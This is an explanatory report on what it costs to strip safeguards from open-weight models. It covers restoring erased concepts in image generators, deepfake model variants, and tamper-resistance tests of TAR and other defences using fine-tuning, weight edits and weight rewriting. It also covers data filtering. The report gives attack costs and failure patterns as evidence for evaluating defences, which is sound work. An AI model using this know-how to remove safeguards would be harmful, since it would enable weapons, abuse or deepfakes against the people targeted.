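| Unified Concept Editing | Weights | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | How the model runs | 23.0% | 79.5% |
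| Negative Prompt | How the model runs | 28.6% | 76.2% |

The average rate over the seven methods rose from 9.9% to 57.9%, about three-quarters of the original model's rate. The last two methods steer the generator away from a subject while it makes the picture. The search brought the erased subjects back completely with these two, and a person running the generator at home could leave the steering out, as with a filter. The five methods that alter the weights did better, but the erased objects still came back half the time on average.

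The search did not recover some objects. With Forget-Me-Not, for instance, the classifier still recognised almost no churches, chain saws or spaniels. For artistic styles, 50 people compared the results with real examples of each artist's work, and the researchers report recovering the style from every model.

Most of what the search recovered in the main test was probably still in the generator's weights, rather than learned during the search. Pham and colleagues checked this by trying to recover subjects that Stable Diffusion had probably never seen, and by training small models on handwritten digits with one digit left out, then trying to recover that digit. The search worked much worse in both cases.

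The experiment didn't test restoring a subject by further training, because the researchers considered that trivial for anyone with enough example pictures. Restoring an erased subject should take no more training than adding a new one, since part of it usually remains. The 200 pictures used to teach a model an unknown character are therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the number needed, and a training run of about 16 minutes gives an idea of the time.

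Later evaluations have mostly widened the tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes several more attacks on erased models, including one that looks for suitable wording without access to the generator. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises earlier tests for checking only the subject that the developer had named. If someone erases "vehicle", for example, those tests did not check whether the generator also stopped drawing cars and red cars, as it should.

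Tests of new methods in 2026 still relied heavily on asking for the erased subject by name. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* tests the erasure of single objects on 200 pictures from each altered model, all requested as a photo of the erased object. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) follows the protocol of earlier work, scoring how well pictures match the erased name and how much the quality of other subjects suffers. These scores are useful for estimating what an ordinary user will see, but they are poor evidence of whether someone who has the weights could get the subject back.

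Pham and two of his co-authors returned to the problem in 2025 with Rohit Gandikota, who had led the work on Erased Stable Diffusion. In November 2026, *What Remains After Concept Erasure* proposed auditing erased generators with probes of their internal activity. Such an audit could catch a subject that remains in the weights even when no request produces it, but it would not make the subject any harder to put back.

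### What it costs to add a person

The same kind of training can add a particular person's likeness to a generator, which no safeguard in the original model was meant to cover. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 of these altered generators, or deepfake variants, on one large sharing site up to December 2024. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

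According to model descriptions and online tutorials, making one of these variants takes as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. These figures don't come from a controlled test. Some of the most popular variants used around 200 pictures, so 20 is probably the low end for a usable result. The 15-minute figure is plausible, because Creţu and colleagues also put this kind of training at under an hour on a small processor. Renting an RTX 4090, which has enough memory, for 15 minutes at the price given earlier would cost about 20 cents.

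Four-fifths of the deepfake variants were low-rank add-ons. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the Flux add-ons in the study's sample from that site were deepfake variants.

The harm falls almost entirely on women. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,083 deepfake model variants by hand and found that 96% depicted women, with no sign that any of the people had consented. Some were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers generated no pictures. They inferred from tags and descriptions that many variants were meant for sexual images, so they can't say how often people used them that way.

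Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a variant, about half had uploaded only one, while a single account had uploaded 975. Users could tip creators in the site's own currency, and tips for all the variants totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per variant. Money did not motivate most uploaders, although some may have earned more through private commissions, which the study did not cover.

The sites' rules seem to have made a difference when enforced. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it shows, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake variants there. The other site had no clear ban on using a person's likeness, and it hosted far more. It did ban photorealistic depictions of minors and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for abuse imagery. The researchers found no variants there designed to produce such depictions. The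 study stops at December 2024, and either site may have changed its rules since.

### Why image generators are easier to alter

Image generators are much smaller than the leading language models. The largest of those need a cluster, but image generators run on ordinary computers, so hardware keeps few people from using them. According to Creţu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion makes a picture in seconds on a graphics processor and in minutes without one.

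The results of altering an image generator are also easier to check, because the person who retrained it can look at the pictures. A beginner often can't tell whether an altered chatbot's answers are correct.

One altered language model can serve everyone who wants a chatbot without refusals, but a deepfake variant depicts one person, so anyone who wants to target somebody else has to make another. This partly explains why one site had about ten times as many deepfake variants in 2024 as the number of altered language models 10a Labs counted in 2026. Having to make a new variant for each target gives private individuals some protection, but not much, because it takes only 20 pictures and 15 minutes.

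### Abuse imagery in numbers

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, regularly publishes counts of how much of it is AI-made. In October, the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and just over 4,500, a rise of 40%. They cover only still images.

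IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos for 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The Independent reports that 3,440 of the 2025 items were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

The total for 2024 works out at about 7,000, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of stills appears to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again in 2026. The recent 40% rise is therefore measured from a low year, but the IWF found nearly as many stills in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

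AI-made material is still a small proportion of the 312,030 reports the IWF confirmed in 2025. A report can cover many images, so the two sets of figures can't be divided to get a percentage. The figures also depend on where analysts looked. The published totals don't show which software made each image, so they can't be used to work out how much of the material came from open generators with their safeguards removed.

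US figures are even harder to interpret. AI-linked reports to the US hotline for missing and exploited children rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports involved users making or possessing AI-made material, and more than 30,000 involved attempts to make it. The researchers who published the comparison warn that changes in detection and reporting may account for some of the rise.

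### Laws on models made for abuse

Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the British Parliament extended the ban on indecent photographs of children to realistic computer-made images in 1994, and that a 2009 law covers some images that are obviously artificial. Lawyers quoted in it see some uncertainty about which offence applies to images in between.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, goes further by covering image generators made to produce child sexual abuse images (section 72). Free Press Journal reports a maximum sentence of five years for developing such a model and describes adapting or distributing one as already illegal. That description may be premature, because the official text of the section has carried the label "prospective", which marks a provision not yet in force.

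Another section of the Act, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for producing fake intimate images. In 2025, Hawkins and colleagues reported criticism that UK law punished people for sharing deepfakes but not for making them. The new offence applies before any image is made, to the person who makes or shares the altered generator.

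In March 2026, European Union legislators were still negotiating new criminal laws on AI-made abuse material, and IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) urged them to ban it in every form.

These laws add a risk of prison, which the cost formula leaves out, and give sites a stronger reason to remove such models, but the 15 minutes and the 20 cents stay the same. The laws could matter a great deal to casual users, who depend on someone else's work. They matter less to a person who trains a model at home and shares it with nobody, because the police are unlikely to learn of it unless they find the computer.

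The law also affects what researchers can measure, and was one reason Creţu and colleagues had to use a stand-in. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to let approved organisations possess these generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. If ministers use this power, evaluators could check a generator's safeguards directly before its developer releases the weights.

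## Testing a claim that a safeguard resists tampering

Most of the safeguards covered so far were not designed to withstand someone who can change the weights. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that can, and they usually report how many training steps a safeguard survives, such as 5,000. A step, or update, is one round of training in which the software processes a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what counted as failure and how hard the testers tried to cause it.

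### Counting updates until the safeguard fails

Tamper resistance is how much an attacker must spend on changing the weights before a safeguard fails. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure it in updates. They start from the attacker's loss, a number that training pushes down as the model's answers get closer to the ones the attacker wants. Tamper resistance is then the number of updates before the loss first falls to a chosen threshold:

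**τ = smallest t for which E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε**

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, L for the loss on the attacker's examples and ε for the threshold. E means the average over the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never reaches the threshold, τ is infinite.

The result depends on the attack as well as the model. In one worked example, a model with a single weight learns a single harmful answer. The loss starts at 0.5, and the attack succeeds once it falls below a threshold of 0.05. An attacker who moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance at each update needs 115 updates, and one who moves it 2% needs 57. With a stricter threshold of 0.005, the slower attacker needs 230.

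A claim about attackers in general has to hold for the fastest attack it covers. Testers can try only some of the possible attacks. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the number of steps a safeguard can withstand, but a safeguard that survives every test may still fail against an attack nobody tried. The average in the formula also slightly overstates resistance, because a real attacker can repeat a run and keep the best result.

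Most studies report accuracy on hazardous questions or the share of harmful requests a model answers, not the loss itself. The choice of threshold and judge therefore affects these results as much as it affects removal costs.

### From steps to money

To turn a step count into a cost, someone has to price everything around it:

**cost = preparation + data + (settings tried × runs per setting × steps × cost per step) + labour + checking**

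The cost of a step depends on the size of the model and how much text each step processes. By the earlier rule of thumb, 5,000 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model take about 2.8 GPU-hours with 32 examples of 200 tokens per step, and about 56 GPU-hours with 64 examples of 2,000 tokens. At $2.00 an hour, that is about $6 or $113. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts 10,000 steps in a study of 6.9-billion-parameter models at about $200, or 2 cents a step. The post adds that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed changes with model size, so these figures are little help in estimating the cost for a trillion-parameter model.

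The failed runs can cost more than the successful one. Trying 40 settings for the full 5,000 steps each would cost between $225 and $4,500 at the same rates, although an attacker can stop a bad run early.

Preparation is easy to overlook because it isn't included in the count of training updates. Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from a very small language model, then rewrote the model's weights without changing any of its answers. After the rewriting, the model recovered the skill in 25 updates instead of 280. This comparison comes from a single run, but the rewriting needs no training or data, so counting only updates would miss a way to make the attack about eleven times faster.

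### What an attack budget includes

The attack budget, or what the testers allow the attacker to spend, has at least five dimensions:

- Steps: the number of updates in each run.
- Examples: how many the attacker has, and how closely they match the subject that the safeguard covers.
- Computing time: the total for all runs, including the failures and any preparation.
- Settings tried: the number of different training configurations, and how often the testers repeated each one.
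- Types of attack: full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning, weight edits, and methods that act on the model while it runs.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare claims of tamper resistance with the ratings on residential safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know which tools and how much time the rating covers, and don't expect it to cover explosives. A claim that a safeguard survives 5,000 steps gives the length of the attack but not the methods used.

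Leaving one dimension out of a test can reverse its result. In this invented example, the same type of attack is used on two safeguards, with the same examples. The figures show how many harmful requests the model answers afterwards.

| Attack budget | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps, one setting | 10% | 40% |
| 5,000 steps, best of 40 settings | 85% | 45% |

A developer who saw only the first row would choose safeguard A, even though an attacker willing to try 40 settings could remove it more easily than the alternative.

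*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested two defences, RepNoise and BECON, against the same attack. In the first run, RepNoise had the better (lower) harmfulness score, 15.7 against 27.5. Over three runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), RepNoise averaged 32.3 and BECON 25.6. An attacker would keep the most harmful of the three models, which scored 44 for RepNoise and 27 for BECON.

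An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) reports that the method, RepNoise, was very sensitive to training settings and random seeds. With one seed the defence held for three passes through the attacker's examples, and with another it failed after one. For that reason, the main paper leaves out averages over several seeds. The developers also found a stronger attack that defeated RepNoise, and reported it only in the appendix.

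### How TAR's 5,000 steps became 500

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is the best-known attempt at a tamper-resistant safeguard. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama 3 8B to suppress knowledge useful for making weapons. They first scrambled the model's internal processing of hazardous text. Then they repeatedly simulated an attack of up to 64 steps and adjusted the weights so that the model could still only guess at questions about hazardous topics after the attack. A separate part of the training kept the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original.

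The result was tested with multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but don't ask directly about the most dangerous details. General ability is measured by the score on a broad test that leaves out subjects related to those questions.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average | General ability without TAR | General ability with TAR |
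|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Models treated with four other methods of suppressing the biology knowledge scored between 61% and 66% after the same attacks, so TAR was a large improvement on these tests. It helped much less with refusals. After attack, a model trained with a version of TAR meant to preserve refusals still answered 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

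According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning by 28 attackers. Qi's team reran three of the attacks with the TAR developers' own code, five times each, changing only the random seed. The developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy on the biology questions. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

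The attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one, or made a minor change to the training schedule. TAR's protection seemed to depend partly on training becoming unstable in its first few steps, so steadying those steps weakened it.

How the questions were asked also mattered. An early version of TAR scored about 25% in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format and had people or another model read the answers. The standard test had missed knowledge that was still in the model. A later version fixed this weakness but became too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

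The 28 attackers were also less varied than the number suggested. In the biology tests, 20 of them used the same method on the same examples with different settings. One of the original attacks, which used low-rank fine-tuning, had already largely broken the safeguard in the developers' results, but they averaged it with the others in the main table.

Tamirisa and colleagues then corrected the paper. They found that their ordinary training text contained a lot of hazardous material, which explained the weakness to chat questions. They also found that a software fault had overridden their chosen seeds, so the test attacks only used example orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. With both problems fixed, TAR held up consistently for 500 steps, but results varied from run to run at 1,000. In the current version, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" and report 26 attacks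 on the biology version of TAR, most of them 500 steps long. At 2 cents a step, the claimed resistance fell from about $100 of computing per run to about $10.

The corrected paper shows another limit. One type of attack beat earlier versions of TAR, reaching 58.7% on the biology questions, but it reached only 29.7% after the developers added a short version of it to the simulations. They reasonably present this as evidence that they can patch weaknesses. It also suggests that TAR protects best against attacks its developers have anticipated, and attackers can use others.

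### Searching for the strongest attack

TAR's history shows why testers should look for an attacker's best result, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a standard way to do so. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine types of tampering. They made 40 attempts at each combination of model and attack, about 7,560 in all, with software choosing the settings. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with an added defence.

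The researchers used an automated judge to score each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and accepted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that never refuses but has lost much of its general knowledge. One model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18% when they searched only for the highest harmfulness score.

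Every model, including the five with defences, exceeded 0.74 on harmfulness under at least one attack. TAR was the most effective defence, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A few tests on larger models gave no sign that they resist tampering better. Llama 3 70B reached a harmfulness of 0.93 under an attack that raised the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

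An attacker has to make the 40 attempts on only one model. If each attempt took five minutes, as Volkov's removal did, the computing for all 40 would cost about $7 at $2.00 an hour.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred. *TamperBench* covers few large models and relies mainly on one automated score. It also tests whether models refuse requests, not whether they lack dangerous knowledge, so it is little help in judging models that never learned a dangerous subject.

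### Attacks that the developers left out

TAR's developers said they had considered only fine-tuning, but attackers can use other methods. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two that need little compute and no training: a weight edit, and a manipulation of the running model that leaves its weights unchanged. They tried both on TAR and on SEAM, a safeguard designed so that training on harmful examples damages the model's general ability. Attack success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the set of test requests.

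The weight edit accounted for most of the effect. On one set of requests, it raised the share that an 8-billion-parameter model answered from 13% to 85% with ordinary refusal training, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. SEAM therefore offered little protection against a method it was not designed for, while TAR still blocked most requests. But the model with TAR scored about 20 points lower on general knowledge than the model with ordinary refusal training.

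These rates assume a very patient attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 differently edited versions of the model answered it. When they instead used only the version that did best on a separate set of requests, SEAM's rate was still 58%, but TAR's fell to 6%, barely above its rate before the attack. A misuser could put every request to every version, but would then have to read up to 96 answers to each and recognise a good one.

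The figures for TAR are uncertain for other reasons too. Kuo and colleagues trained the safeguards themselves, so their versions may be weaker or stronger than the originals. On another set of requests, their TAR model answered 29% before any attack, an exception to the "under 10%" figure. The paper also reports that the edit succeeded on 33% of that set in one place and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same search.

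They also trained models to resist the weight edit. On a small model, this cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper that tested three open-weight models, likewise argues that testing resistance to fine-tuning alone is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate the model more cheaply without training.

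### Why removing the information is no guarantee

Tests by Qi and colleagues suggest that RepNoise and TAR did not completely remove hazardous information from models, which leaves something for an attacker to recover. Training a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. A TAR model regained much of its hazardous biology knowledge after training on text that TAR's developers had chosen as safe.

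Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, proved with his colleagues in the 2026 paper that a model that reveals nothing about a harmful subject is not necessarily slow to learn it. They measure what the model reveals by mutual information, which is zero when the model's output gives an observer no information about the right answer.

A simple example is a model that multiplies its input by a weight, where the right answer is the input itself. A developer releases it with the weight set to 0, so it always outputs 0. One training update of the right size moves the weight to 1, which makes every answer correct. Now suppose the model multiplies its input by two weights. If the developer sets one to 0 and the other to 1, the model also recovers in one update. If both are 0, it never recovers under this kind of training, because changing either weight alone has no effect on the output. Both versions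 always output 0 before training, so their outputs don't show which one resists it.

Large models are much more complicated, so Rosati and colleagues also tested two that have 6.9 billion parameters and differ in their training data. The developers had filtered hazardous biology out of the data for one. After 293 updates, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, it reached 69.3%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly by rewriting its weights. It then took 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy instead of 125, while the filtered model, as released, took 150.

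They suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers allow for rewriting. Their results don't fully support this, because the rewritten filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54.0% against 60.0%) on questions that weren't in the attacker's training set. These figures also come from three runs with a wide spread, and 293 updates is a short attack. The experiment does show that a recovery time measured on the weights as released can be too high, since an attacker can rewrite them first at almost no cost.

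### Whether a breakable safeguard is worth having

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR. They argue that it still raises attackers' initial costs, and that developers should use it alongside other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that such safeguards may raise costs in some cases, and say the safeguards could also help against weaker threats, such as a business accidentally weakening a model's refusals.

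*TamperBench* gives this argument some support. Hossain and colleagues also tried a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples, which is closer to an accident than to a determined attack. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for the purpose, cut one model's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuning barely helped against the full-strength attack, after which harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 in every case. TAR passed a similar test when its developers trained it on economics texts, which raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two.

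Making a safeguard harder to remove does less to prevent deliberate removal than accidental removal, because one person can remove it and share the resulting model. If the developers also publish the base model, an attacker can train that instead and avoid the stronger refusals.

The safeguard also makes the model less capable for ordinary users, whether or not anyone attacks it. TAR's biology version lost 12.6 points of general ability in its developers' own tests. A developer would need strong evidence that the safeguard stops real misusers before accepting that loss, and an average over 500-step attacks is probably not enough.

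### A checklist for reading such claims

Most of the evidence comes from researchers testing their own or each other's methods, because the developers of leading open-weight models have disclosed little testing of this kind, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* noted in 2025. A good report on a tamper-resistant safeguard should answer these questions:

- What counted as failure? The report should give the threshold and the judge, and say whether the testers chose them before seeing the results.
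- How many steps did each attack run for, and how much text did each step process? Without both, a reader can't convert the steps into GPU-hours.
- What did the whole attack cost, including preparation, data, failed settings and labour?
- How many settings did the testers try, and did they search separately for each safeguard?
- How often did they repeat each run with a different random seed? The worst result for the defender should appear beside the average.
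- Which types of attack did they try, and which did they leave out? Weight edits and other methods without training belong in the test, and so does rewriting the weights before training starts.
- How did an undefended model do under the same attacks?
- Did the attacked model keep its general ability? If not, a high harmfulness score may describe a model that is no use to a misuser.
- What happened during the attack? A safeguard may fail early and the model may break later, which a single test at the end would miss. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks safety and ability throughout the attack and combines the results into one measure.
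- What did the safeguard cost before any attack, in general ability and in refusals of harmless requests?
- How large was the model? Results at 8 billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times the size.
- Did anyone outside the development team try to break it, and did they have the weights and the code?

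## The cost of restoring knowledge left out of training

The tamper-resistant safeguards described so far mostly suppress knowledge that a model already has. Data filtering leaves the knowledge out of training, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes far more text and computing than removing refusals.

Filtering training data is therefore the safeguard most likely to cost an attacker a substantial sum to undo. The amount is unknown because most experiments have measured something else or stopped before the attacker succeeded.

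### Two measures that are easy to confuse

To price a recovery, researchers choose a level of skill and measure the computing needed to bring the filtered model up to it. They usually choose the level of an identical model trained on unfiltered data:

**recovery share = computing needed to bring the filtered model level with the unfiltered one ÷ computing used to train the filtered model**

If restoring the knowledge took 100% of the compute used in the original training, the attacker might as well train a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, so if restoring the knowledge to a model of that size took 0.1% of the training compute, the attacker would need 2,100 GPU-hours, or $4,200 at $2.00 an hour.

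Researchers also report a "compute slowdown", which measures how little the filtered model knows:

**slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to know the subject equally well**

Suppose a developer spends 7,000 GPU-hours training a model without medical text, and it knows as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained for one GPU-hour. Filtering has slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000. An attacker could still spend little to restore the missing knowledge, because the filtered model has already learned language, arithmetic and the neighbouring sciences and lacks only the medicine.

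### Filtering whole documents

The largest public experiment on attacking filtered models comes from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They then tested the models on hazardous-biology questions much like those used to test TAR.

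Their filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms and kept any that contained fewer than two, which was more than 90% of the total. The strict version removed the rest. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. The filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, which would cost about $5,800 at $2.00 per GPU-hour, although the researchers estimated that it took less than 1% as many arithmetic operations as training.

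The researchers also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice questions, well above random guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of general ability in the filtered models.

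They then attacked the models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge of biology.

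The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, which costs $68 at $2.00 per GPU-hour and $157 at the median H200 price given earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little money.

The experiment therefore gives only a lower limit, about $100 in computing, on the cost of a full recovery by this type of attack. The attackers used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. The upper limit is the cost of training such a model again, roughly 42,000 GPU-hours or $84,000 by the earlier rule of thumb. That figure is probably too high, since the rule assumes slower processors than the H100.

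Other attacks may also work faster. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of a filtered model of the same size before training it, the model recovered sooner. But they trained it on questions and answers instead of scientific papers, which may have partly taught it how to handle the test.

### The data may cost more than the computing

O'Brien and colleagues did not have to gather the text for their attack, because another team had already assembled 24,453 documents on the subject. That team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. Even $20,000 would be more than a hundred times the computing bill for their attack.

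The $200,000 also paid for the test questions, so the text alone cost less. But the text is a fairly harmless stand-in for material that teaches someone to do real damage, which should be harder to find and check. Nobody has measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker uses a cheap, carelessly assembled collection.

Once someone has collected the material needed to teach a model the missing knowledge, others can reuse it, just as they can reuse an altered model, so the expense falls on the first person to collect it. That person needs to know the subject well enough to judge the material, so they probably need the model's help less.

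### Filtering single words

A developer who filters whole documents must keep or discard each one in full, even when only a small part is unwanted, such as a single mention of salmonella in an article about growing vegetables indoors. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, they replaced each unwanted token with a placeholder. In the other, they left the token in the text but did not train the model to predict it.

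The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest, replacing the medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for filtering whole documents. The filtered models scored at around the level of guessing on two medical exams. They became slightly worse at biology, with no detectable loss in other subjects.

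The 7,000-fold slowdown probably rests on some extrapolation. Rathi and Radford calculated it from a line relating computing to skill in their unfiltered models. Their largest model is about 30 times the size of the smallest. In this kind of experiment, the amount of training text normally grows in proportion to model size, so the largest run would have taken about 900 times as much computing as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 falls outside that range.

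It also differs from what an attacker would spend. In a separate test, Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model on medical text. They compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed to undo a well-known unlearning method.

| Safeguard on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Tokens needed to recover, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
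| Unlearning after training | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Reading medical tokens without training on them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens | 13 |

Replacing tokens was more than 200 times as effective as filtering documents when measured by slowdown, but about nine times as effective when measured by the number of tokens an attacker needed. That is still a large improvement, but a cost estimate based on the slowdown would be badly wrong.

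As models grew, the slowdown increased, but the tokens needed for recovery fell as a proportion of the original training. That proportion fell faster for unlearned models, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with size. Because total training also grows with size, the attacker's cost in dollars could rise or fall.

The result for document filtering is also much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as the alternatives. The studies differed in subject, model size, stopping point and the safeguards they compared with filtering. Medical knowledge may also be harder to remove by filtering out whole documents, because so many ordinary texts mention medicine.

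Neither study used a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses. Filtering could then be less effective for larger models, where it matters most.

### What OpenAI's staff could add to gpt-oss

OpenAI tested a stronger attacker on a much larger model, the 120b version of gpt-oss. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related collections. In the worst-case test described earlier, Wallace and colleagues trained the model in biology and hacking with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

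The imagined attacker has good training software and can collect specialist data, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2.00 an hour, a seven-figure budget buys between 500,000 and 5 million GPU-hours, and gpt-oss's original training took 2.1 million. The upper part of that range would cover the whole training run, so the assumption that the attacker cannot build such a model depends mainly on them lacking the expertise and data to do so and being unable to afford failed attempts.

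In biology, the altered model improved substantially. It did one point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and worse than o3 on the other internal tests. It remained worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It was usually better than all the open-weight models available at the time, but often only slightly. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do.

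Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. These are the cheap parts of the attack, and they add little to the model's own knowledge.

The hacking results barely changed. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively to use software tools. After training on 264 security puzzles, it scored slightly higher on the professional ones, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the longer simulated attacks without hints. Other methods of improving it added no more than four points.

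The test gives its weakest evidence on missing knowledge. OpenAI halved the biology text in gpt-oss's training data but not in o4-mini's, yet the two models did about equally well on biology once the researchers had removed their refusals. The halving seems to have had little effect, which would make sense if a model can learn most of a subject from the remaining half. Wallace and colleagues suggest that adding biology text back might therefore bring attackers no quick gains, but they did not try it. They also list restoring the filtered documents as something that could make the model more capable.

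These results give a reasonable upper limit on what a criminal group or a small company could do, since either would have weaker methods and less money than OpenAI. They give no limit for a government or a large AI company that can afford to resume pre-training with the missing documents, or to train its own model. They also don't cover later attackers with better methods, and Wallace and colleagues say that their specialist data was small and incomplete.

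### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with deliberately reduced hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with the cyber-related material. Nobody outside the company has verified either figure.

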